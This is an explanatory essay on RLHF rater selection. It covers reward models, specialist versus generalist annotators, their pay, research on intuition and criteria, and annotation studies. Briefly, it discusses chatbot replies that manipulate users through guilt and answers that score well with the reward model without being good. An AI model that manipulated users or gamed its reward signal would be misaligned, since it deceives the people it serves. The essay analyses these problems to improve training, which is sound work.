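# Who should rate AI outputs: practitioners, theory-trained experts or generalist annotators

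## How human ratings train AI systems, and who gives them

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This gives it a good command of language and a lot of information, but no particular tendency to answer questions usefully. Later stages change how it answers, and for much of that work developers pay people to read and judge the model's outputs. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

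The judgements become training data, so raters have some influence, usually small and hard to trace, over what users of the finished system read. A developer therefore has to decide whether to buy judgements from people who know the quality being rated from practice, people who have studied it formally, or ordinary careful readers, who generally cost much less.

### From one choice to a changed model

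Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that his brother wants to borrow most of his savings, and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. Answer A mentions how warmly he has spoken of his brother, adds that people who turn family away at such a moment often regret it for years, and ends by expressing confidence that he will do the right thing. Answer B lists questions he could ask about repayment and notes that saying no would not make him a bad brother. A rater reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one. The choice depends largely on whether the rater finds answer A manipulative. It appeals to guilt and mentions only the regrets that follow a refusal, but a rater could also read it as a warm reminder of something the man plainly cares about.

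If the rater picks B, the resulting record contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. This is called a preference comparison, and in its simplest form it leaves out the rater's reasons.

Developers collect these comparisons in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters, called labellers in the paper, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, because ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields thirty-six. The dataset had about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then used the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer changed so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.

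No rater ever supplies the score. The reward model has only the choices to learn from, and the link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point it is 73%, and if A leads by two points it is 88%. The gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds. For example, if three in four raters prefer B, the odds are three to one, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points for B. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so OpenAI had to set the zero point separately. It shifted the scores so that answers written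 by its own labellers averaged 0.

Training uses the formula to fit the reward model's scores to raters' choices. The reward model scores both answers, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose answer B but the reward model scores answer A two points higher, the formula gives that choice a probability of only 12%, and the penalty is 2.13. If B were two points ahead, the penalty would be 0.13. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty. The same weights score every other answer, so one choice about a loan between brothers also slightly shifts the scores of replies that the rater never saw. Those replies may lean on guilt, as answer A does, or they may only resemble it in length or tone, because the record doesn't include the rater's reason for rejecting A.

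In the last step, the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, without human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model, to limit the risk of answers that score well without being good. The rater takes no part in this step, so the choice of B affects the answer the man with the brother gets only through the reward model's imitation of that choice.

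Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI had again hired these labellers for the purpose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

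### Three kinds of rater

The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who rated it. Unless the developer adjusts for this, a choice by someone with twenty years' experience counts as much as a choice by someone with none, so it matters who the raters are.

A practitioner is a rater who learned to recognise a quality through work or personal experience. For the reply about the loan, that could be an experienced counsellor with many clients whose relatives press them for money or attention. A theory-trained rater learned through formal study of the concept, like a philosopher who studies manipulation and can explain how it differs from honest persuasion. "Specialist" covers both. A generalist is a rater whom a company hires without asking for particular knowledge of the subject. Generalists include crowdworkers, who pick up short tasks on online marketplaces.

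One person can hold more than one of these roles. A counsellor may have written a doctorate on coercive relationships. Doctors and lawyers usually have both theoretical training and practical experience, because they take a degree and then work for years, so recruiting "doctors" as raters does not separate the two. A rater's role also changes with the item. For a tax calculation, a counsellor and a philosopher are probably both generalists. A woman who grew up with a controlling father may be a practitioner on questions of manipulation without any formal qualification, although a recruiter would very likely list her as a generalist.

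### How hiring changed

InstructGPT's raters were generalists. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who did well on a screening test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot potentially harmful outputs. These labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out labellers with 69.6%, which suggests that labellers within this population were fairly interchangeable. The experiment included no specialists, so it could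 not show whether they would have chosen differently.

By September 2025, at least one large developer wanted a different kind of rater. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employed about 1,500 people to annotate data for its chatbot Grok. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the company asked them on a Thursday night to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning. More than 200 did so. On the Friday evening, 12 September, xAI dismissed at least 500 people by email, saying "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day it announced that it would "immediately" expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, but it gave no starting number, which makes the promise hard to check.

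xAI kept hiring specialists into 2026, including accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on 3 June that recruitment had stopped, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. A fuller version of the story, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, adds that those people described the pause as temporary and attributed it at least partly to an overloaded human resources department. The pause is therefore weak evidence that xAI had lost faith in specialists. Within a week, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported new recruitment, and on 9 June the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

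xAI is unusual in employing its tutors directly. Its rivals mostly go through outside firms, and the largest sums change hands there.

### What specialist rating costs

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Surge AI and Outlier, a Scale AI platform, do similar business. On Outlier, cardiologists devise complex cardiac cases, review reports written by a model and rank its responses, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), an account of an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Specialists on such platforms may also write the rubrics, or lists of criteria, that others use to score outputs.

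Almost every pay figure in circulation comes from a company that sells this work or recruits for it. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected Mercor's figures in September 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* repeats some higher figures that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements.

| Work | US dollars per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
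| Doctors, Mercor | 110–250 | Mercor's advertisements, via Dagens PS |
| Lawyers, Mercor | 60–150 | Mercor's advertisements, via Dagens PS |
| All Mercor experts, average | 111, or about 125 | Mercor's website, and its chief executive, via Dagens PS |
| Doctors in the United States, Outlier | up to 180 | Outlier's advertisements, via Infobae |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to 400 | Recruiters' advertisements, via PYMNTS |
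| AI trainers of all kinds, average | 31 | Mercor's compilation from three job sites, via Dagens PS |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines, Outlier | up to 7.50 | Outlier's advertisements, via Infobae |

An advertised rate is often a ceiling, and some workers report earning far less. Rates also vary widely for what seems to be the same expertise. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, it showed Surge AI advertising $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The job board has its own interest in the trade, and the category is broad enough that part of the gap must reflect different jobs. Even so, a twelvefold difference suggests that pay is a poor guide to how well someone judges.

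Estimates of scale need the same caution. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says its network has over 100,000 people and claims that demand from AI developers is three to four times what the company can supply. Fewer people are actually at work. According to company figures in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That comes to around $930 a week each, or about eight hours at the company's average rate. For most of these specialists, rating is a side job. The business is still large, with annualised gross revenue of roughly $2 billion by June 2026, according to the Turkish news site Bianet.

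Generalists still work in the trade. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so the other 70% are not experts. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that one Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000 data labellers at its peak, before Mercor abruptly closed it.

The benefit of the extra money is less clear. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but Bianet describes its screening as a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses technical depth, cadence and enunciation. Speaking well about a subject and telling good answers from bad ones are different skills, and selection tests can fail to distinguish them. Working conditions also matter, because tight time limits make specialists rush their judgements. A communications expert who spoke to Bianet under a false name recalled that the client on her project sharply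 cut the time allowed for each task, and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over.

A cardiologist's licence is at least a sensible place to start when choosing someone to rate a cardiac report, but it is much harder to say which credential to ask for when rating the reply to the man with the brother. The counsellor's licence is evidence of supervised work with clients, and the philosopher's doctorate is evidence that she can defend an account of manipulation. Neither directly shows that its holder will pick out a manipulative sentence in a chatbot's answer more reliably than a careful reader would. Some sellers expect credentials to matter less for this kind of work. *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, a piece of investor research from Sacra, reports that Prolific expects the next wave of demand to come from companions, therapy and education, where personality matters more. Prolific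 has a commercial interest in that prediction, since it sells access to verified participants. By Mercor's own averages, developers pay three to four times as much for an expert as for an ordinary AI trainer, but that doesn't show whether the credential identifies the person who judges best.

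## How a rater reaches a judgement: recognition and explicit criteria

Suppose an experienced counsellor and a philosopher who studies manipulation rate the two replies about the loan, and both pick answer B. The counsellor reacted at once to the line about people who regret turning family away, because she has heard many clients repeat something like it. The philosopher asked whether the line gives the man a reason to lend the money or only makes refusing feel shameful, and decided it mostly does the latter. Their recorded ratings are identical, so the reward model learns the same thing from both. On other items, though, the two raters will probably make different mistakes. How much a developer should pay for either rater depends on how well each way of judging works, which psychologists have argued about since the 1950s.

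### Recognition

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Being able to state the rules of comedy, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for telling jokes well. Ryle argued that skill can't consist in consulting rules before acting, because consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. Doing it well would require consulting another rule first, and so on without end. The same argument applies to rubrics. If a rubric penalises "undue emotional pressure", a rater still has to recognise which sentences exert it, and any lines added to explain the term would also take judgement to apply.

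The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words. One of his examples, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, but they couldn't describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Ryle and Polanyi describe what skill is like when people have it, but their work gives little help in telling someone with tacit knowledge from someone who merely feels sure. The psychologist Gary Klein provided more useful evidence for that by studying the commanders of firefighting companies in the 1980s. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commanders usually thought of only one plan, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. The fire reminded them of patterns they had built up over more than a decade,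 and this brought a plausible plan to mind. They then imagined carrying it out. They went ahead if it seemed to work, tried to modify it if it had a flaw, and moved on to another plan only if that failed.

Chess players seem to work in a similar way. Researchers have estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight, which is why a good move often occurs to a master before any calculation. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon concluded that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer.

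The case closest to a rater's work is that of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then took them through specific incidents in detail and found cues that the nurses were using, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They checked the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned what had been tacit knowledge into a training programme for new staff.

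### Explicit criteria

A rater can also break the quality into parts, judge each part and combine the results. For the loan, the parts might be whether the reply uses guilt, whether it leaves out one side of the decision and whether it presses the man to decide quickly. She can combine these judgements in her head or with a formula.

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared those two ways of combining information in a 1954 book. He reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had made the same predictions, such as whether a student would succeed academically or a patient would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) gives another example of such a task,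 predicting how professors would rate new PhD graduates from test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters. A later review of 136 comparisons, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found a less consistent advantage for the formulas. They did better in 63 comparisons, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

Meehl's formulas needed data on what had happened to the patients or students. A developer has no such data for manipulation, since nobody records whether the man regretted the loan. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula built without outcome data could beat an expert if it had learned only from that expert's judgements.

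Goldberg analysed ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula from the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula still matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist had. The formulas were usually still more accurate than the psychologists when Goldberg built them on some of the patients and tested them on the rest.

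The margin was small. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's had 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Goldberg's algebra shows where the difference came from:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses. G measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best sum. Rₛ measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts his judgements, so it falls when he departs from his usual weighting. C measures whether those departures tend to be right.

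On average G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's score to 77% of that, a loss of about 0.07, and departures from the formula that were right add back a little under 0.05. The psychologists did have some skill that the formula missed, as a believer in tacit knowledge would predict, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

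Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and fitting a formula to the average brought no further gain. Averaging mostly cancels out errors caused by one person's tiredness or distraction, but not mistakes that the whole group shares. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula fitted to judges' judgements will repeat any misconception the judges have in common. The same should be true of a reward model, which developers also fit to people's judgements without any outcome to check them against. For a developer who collects thousands of ratings, inconsistent raters are therefore less of a problem than raters who are all wrong in the same direction.

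Goldberg's result needs caution as an argument for theory-trained raters. He derived his weights from the psychologists' judgements, without asking them to state their criteria. The result supports consistency, however a developer achieves it, but does not show whether experts can state the criteria they apply.

### The argument for practitioners

The case for paying practitioners depends on four claims:

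1. The quality has reliable outward signs.
2. Practitioners have had a real chance to learn those signs, including by finding out when they were wrong.
3. The same signs appear in a chatbot's written answer.
4. Nobody has written the signs down well enough for a generalist to use them.

If all four are true, a practitioner's choice contains information that a developer can't get more cheaply. The claims about reliable signs and the chance to learn them are close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting anyone's intuition. Their agreement is some evidence for those conditions, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had spent his on the successes of experts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

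Kahneman and Klein require the environment to be regular, so that its signs are reliable. A building about to collapse very likely gives some warning, and so does a baby with an infection. There are almost no signs of a share's future price, because traders would already have acted on them. Manipulation probably falls in between. People who pressure their relatives seem to use recurring moves, such as praise followed by guilt, but loving and honest relatives use them too.

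Their other requirement is an adequate opportunity to learn, which means long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses had this, since a blood test soon showed whether they were right. A counsellor can see that a remark has upset a client, but she may wait months to learn whether giving in to a brother did the client any harm, and many clients stop coming before she finds out. Kahneman and Klein say that psychotherapists, like some other professionals, get good feedback on short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones. They also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experienced clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, stockbrokers and court judges performed poorly, while livestock judges, accountants and test pilots did well.

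A counsellor's cases are also a skewed sample. People who gave money under family pressure and were glad they did have little reason to book an appointment. She could therefore learn to see harm in appeals to family feeling that are usually harmless.

The claim that the signs carry over to a chatbot's answer is the weakest of the four for this kind of task. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others that look similar, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A counsellor learned to notice pressure by listening to a person over many sessions, with their tone of voice and family history to help her, but as a rater she has only one prompt and two paragraphs. Some of her skill will surely carry over, but her years in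 practice don't show how much.

Rating AI text does little to fill the gap. The man with the brother never comes back to tell the rater what happened. At most, a platform tells her that she disagreed with a reviewer or with a gold item, whose answer the developer fixed in advance. That teaches her to agree with the reviewer, even when the reviewer is wrong. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where experience teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

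Some raters can check their own judgements. A programmer who rates code, for example, can run it and see whether it fails. Raters have no such test for qualities like manipulation. Someone who has judged ten thousand outputs for manipulation may have learned only which ratings the platform accepts, so any skill at recognising it has to come from outside the rating work.

At least some of the signs the nurses relied on could be written down. It took trained interviewers and a lot of detailed questioning to extract them, but beginners could then learn them. Studying other skills this closely may also reduce how much of them remains unwritten.

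A practitioner's certainty doesn't show that their judgement is skilled. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. A confidence score beside each rating may therefore be less informative than it seems.

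### The argument for theory-trained raters

Someone who has studied manipulation should be able to distinguish it from things that resemble it, such as blunt advice. Because she works from criteria she can state, she should apply the same standard from the first item to the last, and a developer can check her reasoning. She can also handle cases that no practitioner has met before, such as a chatbot that may have no intentions at all, whereas recognition depends on earlier cases.

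The point about unfamiliar cases seems right. According to Kahneman and Klein, even experienced firefighters lacked the patterns they needed when they faced a burning skyscraper whose structural heat shielding had unexpected damage.

The consistency of theory-trained raters is more doubtful. Meehl's and Goldberg's results favour formulas, but a theory-trained rater still combines considerations in her head, and her judgement varies from day to day. The clinicians in these studies were trained professionals too. People who know a rule also often fail to use it. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments would need. The participants answered by intuition and got it wrong, although they knew the relevant rules. A theory-trained rater who reads quickly may likewise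 rate by feel while believing that she is applying a theory.

Being able to check the rater's reasoning is an advantage only if the reasons she gives are the ones that led to her judgement. The experiments on explanation discussed below bear on whether they are. It is also unclear whether she knows what "manipulation" covers, because philosophers who study it haven't agreed on that.

### Is answer A manipulative?

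*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) reviews the main proposals and gives counterexamples to most of them. The table applies four of the proposals to answer A, the reply that appeals to guilt.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Verdict on answer A | Klenk's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The target isn't aware of it, or couldn't easily be | Probably not manipulative, since the guilt is in plain view | An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers who know exactly why are still being manipulated |
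| Bypassing rationality | It gets around conscious deliberation | Manipulative, if the appeal to guilt does this | People also accept a trustworthy witness's word without deliberating |
| Trickery | The influencer intends to cause a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Unclear, because a chatbot may have no intentions | Software can test web pages and adopt a manipulative design that nobody intended |
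| Indifference | It aims at an effect, and an aim to reveal reasons does not explain its form | Depends on how the model came to write it | None: this is the account that Klenk favours |

A philosopher who holds the hidden-influence view could approve answer A, and one who holds the rationality view could reject it, without either making a mistake. Klenk also considers combining several accounts, so that an influence counts as manipulative if it meets the criteria of any one. That would catch more cases but also include each account's false alarms.

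Klenk raises a further problem for every kind of rater. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. He therefore doubts that anyone can reliably identify manipulation from the text alone, without knowing why the speaker chose those words. He is equally doubtful about treating emotional language as a sign of manipulation. If he's right, the counsellor who quickly reacts to the guilt in answer A is relying on a weak cue, and the philosopher lacks the facts she needs for her careful analysis.

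On the indifference account, whether answer A is manipulative depends on the model's training, which the rater can't see. The line about regret might be there because it gives the man something worth considering, or because lines like it scored well. Klenk treats systems tuned for goals other than predicting text as a future possibility, but RLHF already tunes models towards answers that raters approve of. So the training history that would settle the question may include the choices of earlier raters.

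A developer could make the question easier by replacing "is this reply manipulative?" with one that can be answered from the text alone, such as whether the reply mentions possible regrets on both sides. A generalist could probably answer that about as well as a specialist. But the developer would then have to decide which of these narrower features matter, which amounts to choosing an account of manipulation. A philosopher can explain what each choice would include and leave out, and a counsellor can say which features she has seen do harm, but the developer would still have to make the choice.

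### Should raters have to explain their choices?

The counsellor and the philosopher can reject answer A for different reasons. Asking each of them for a short explanation would show whether they objected to the guilt or only to the length of the reply, but having to explain a choice may change it.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that giving reasons can make people's ratings agree less with those of trained tasters. They had 49 college students rate strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The correlation with the trained tasters' ratings was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.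 Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their rating on that.

In another study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is quite close to what a rater does with a long rubric. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute seemed to push students' judgements towards the middle, so the students distinguished less between the courses. Developers who use long rubrics might want to check for the same effect.

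The MIT Press Reader lists several weaknesses of the jam study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. Five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to show much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that a change of mind after giving reasons doesn't prove harm, since the new opinion could be better informed, but they still suggest that it can have bad consequences. The students were also beginners, whereas the trained tasters they failed to match had a vocabulary for jam.

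The effect of explaining a judgement may depend heavily on the rater's vocabulary. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler had people taste a wine, asked some of them to describe it, and then tested whether they could pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine made regular wine drinkers without training worse at recognising it, but not trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. The harm seems to occur in people whose palate has developed further than their vocabulary. The experiment tested memory, so it is only indirect evidence about preference comparisons. But if the pattern carries over, compulsory explanations would do most harm to practitioners without formal training, and less to theory-trained raters, whether or not they also practise.

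Experts' explanations could also serve as instructions for imitating them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, using business proposals that an AI system had generated from patents. Nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored the proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and their reasoning on a few example proposals.

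Lin and colleagues then tried to make a language model score like each expert in turn. They used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. One version of the edit contained only the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasoning on the examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

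| Expert | Accuracy with background only (%) | Accuracy with criteria added (%) | Accuracy with criteria and reasoning added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| B | 31.9 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| C | 23.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| D | 20.3 | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| E | 22.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| F | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| G | 31.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| H | 34.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| I | 38.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scores rest partly on tacit knowledge that their written criteria don't capture. They also point out that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalisations.

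Seven drops out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with about 40 to 150 test scores per expert, which would mean that six of the seven drops involve only one to three scores each. Only expert G's drop is clearly larger. If the criteria made no difference and each of the eight changes was equally likely to be a rise or a drop, seven or more would be drops about 3.5% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Lin and colleagues also tested only one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was already small and dated in 2026, and one editing method, from a line of work that mostly aims to correct facts. A stronger model, or a human generalist given the same criteria in writing, might have made better use of them. The study can't show whether the experts described their standards badly or the model couldn't follow a good description.

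Accuracy also varied by dimension, averaging between 33% and 36% across experts and edits for technical validity, market size and specificity, and below 10% for competitive advantage, the need for the product and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a reader can judge the easier dimensions mostly from the proposal itself, while the harder ones require outside knowledge or a judgement of value. Market size fits this explanation poorly, because elsewhere in the paper they list it among the dimensions that often need outside knowledge.

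About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked the experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point, more often up than down. Those percentages could have come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure is not very trustworthy. But if experts' scores do change that much, probably no model or written standard could reliably predict them exactly.

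A developer therefore has to decide whether raters should explain their choice before or after making it. Raters who explain first may change their choice to fit what they can easily say, while those who explain afterwards may invent reasons. Invented reasons are the smaller problem, because the developer can store the explanation separately and train the reward model on the choice alone.

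## Practitioners and theory-trained raters compared on the same items

If raters who rely on recognition make different mistakes from raters who apply explicit criteria, the differences should show when both groups judge the same items. Researchers at Columbia University came close to running that test in 2019, but they used tweets, not AI outputs.

### Two residents and two students in Chicago

The Columbia team wanted software that could detect aggression and grief in posts by young people involved in Chicago gangs, so that outreach workers could step in before anyone got hurt. Building it required labelled examples. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues compared the labels that two groups of people gave to the same 1,851 tweets with images, from 173 users.

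The practitioners were two Black Chicagoans whom a local violence-prevention organisation had recommended. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. The other two raters, one Black and one white, were women in their early twenties studying for a master's degree in social work. They count as theory-trained only loosely, because their subject was social work in general and the team had chosen them partly for their previous work with young people of colour.

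Each rater decided whether a tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use. The researchers gave the residents no definitions because they wanted to learn from them what those words should cover. The students trained for about two weeks, learning about local gangs and rivalries, observing the accounts of 20 users for a week and practising on 100 posts. They then followed a fixed procedure for each tweet, first reading it without context, then researching its author, the author's contacts and any events it mentioned. The residents finished the whole set in about 48 hours on average.

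| Label | Correlation between the two students | Correlation between the two residents | Correlation between the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

For the last column, Patton and colleagues merged each pair's labels. Their figures for aggression are consistent with counting a tweet as aggressive if either member of the pair flagged it.

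The published percentages imply that one student flagged about 54 tweets as aggressive and the other about 89, with only about 19 in common. The residents flagged about 248 and 375, with about 188 in common. Raw disagreement would make the students look more reliable than the residents (5.7% of tweets versus 13.4%), mostly because both students labeled almost every tweet as not aggressive.

The two pairs disagreed about aggression on 19% of the tweets, or about 350. In 95% of those cases, a resident saw aggression and neither student did. The students flagged about a quarter of the tweets that at least one resident flagged, while the residents flagged more than four-fifths of those that at least one student flagged.

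Nobody checked the tweets against later violence, so the study can't show which pair was right. The residents may have seen signs that the students missed, or they may have needed less evidence before calling something aggressive. Patton and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. Missing a threat could mean the death of someone a resident knows, while for a student it is a minor inconvenience. The students may also have been reluctant to apply a label that fits a stereotype about Black teenagers.

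Hand signs are the best evidence that the residents saw more than the students. The pairs conflicted on about 42% of the 572 tweets with a hand gesture, and those tweets account for roughly 70% of their conflicts over aggression. The residents distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" it, which shows disrespect. A hand gesture didn't make either student significantly more likely to see aggression, and the students disagreed with each other mainly about guns. As Patton and colleagues point out, hiring more students would probably not have revealed that hand signs mattered.

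The labels for substance use also suggest that the residents did not flag more of everything. When a joint was visible and the pairs disagreed, it was nearly always the students who flagged substance use. The residents may still have had a lower threshold for aggression in particular, where a miss could lead to a death.

A researcher then interviewed each resident about 40 tweets on which that resident had disagreed with the other raters or both residents had disagreed with the students. Besides the hand signs, the residents had recognised places and faces. One knew that a handmade card had come from a prison, and labelled the tweet as loss. Both thought a line of people outside a house meant someone was selling drugs there. Both recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had died violently. The residents gave these explanations after labelling, so some may be rationalisations,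 but a researcher can at least check whose faces are in a drawing. The residents also admitted that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident, possibly because they worked so fast.

Local knowledge seems to have mattered much less for loss. The students agreed with each other more than the residents did, and the two pairs' merged labels matched closely. Outsiders can probably recognise grief more easily because people often put it into words. Developers may therefore need practitioners to rate only some of an item's qualities.

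Each group had only two raters, so one unusually cautious student or one unusually wary resident could account for much of the gap. One resident saw aggression in 13.4% of tweets and the other in 20.3%. The groups also had different instructions and worked at different speeds, so the study can't show that lived experience alone caused the gap between them.

### Teaching students what residents know

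A developer might need only a few residents if they can pass on what they know. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier phase of the Chicago project, in which researchers tried this with two other residents, young men who had left gangs.

The two men didn't think of what they knew as expertise and couldn't tell which parts of it would be new to outsiders, so they often left out the most useful details. The researchers had them go through tweets with outsiders, which helped the men see what they needed to explain.

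The men then wrote interpretations of 185 tweets. One tweet seemed to deny a killing, but they recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. They explained that a clapping-hands emoji could stand for shooting someone, and that some users boasted of a killing by naming their marijuana after the dead rival. A student or software without this knowledge could mistake a song lyric for a threat and miss a boast about murder.

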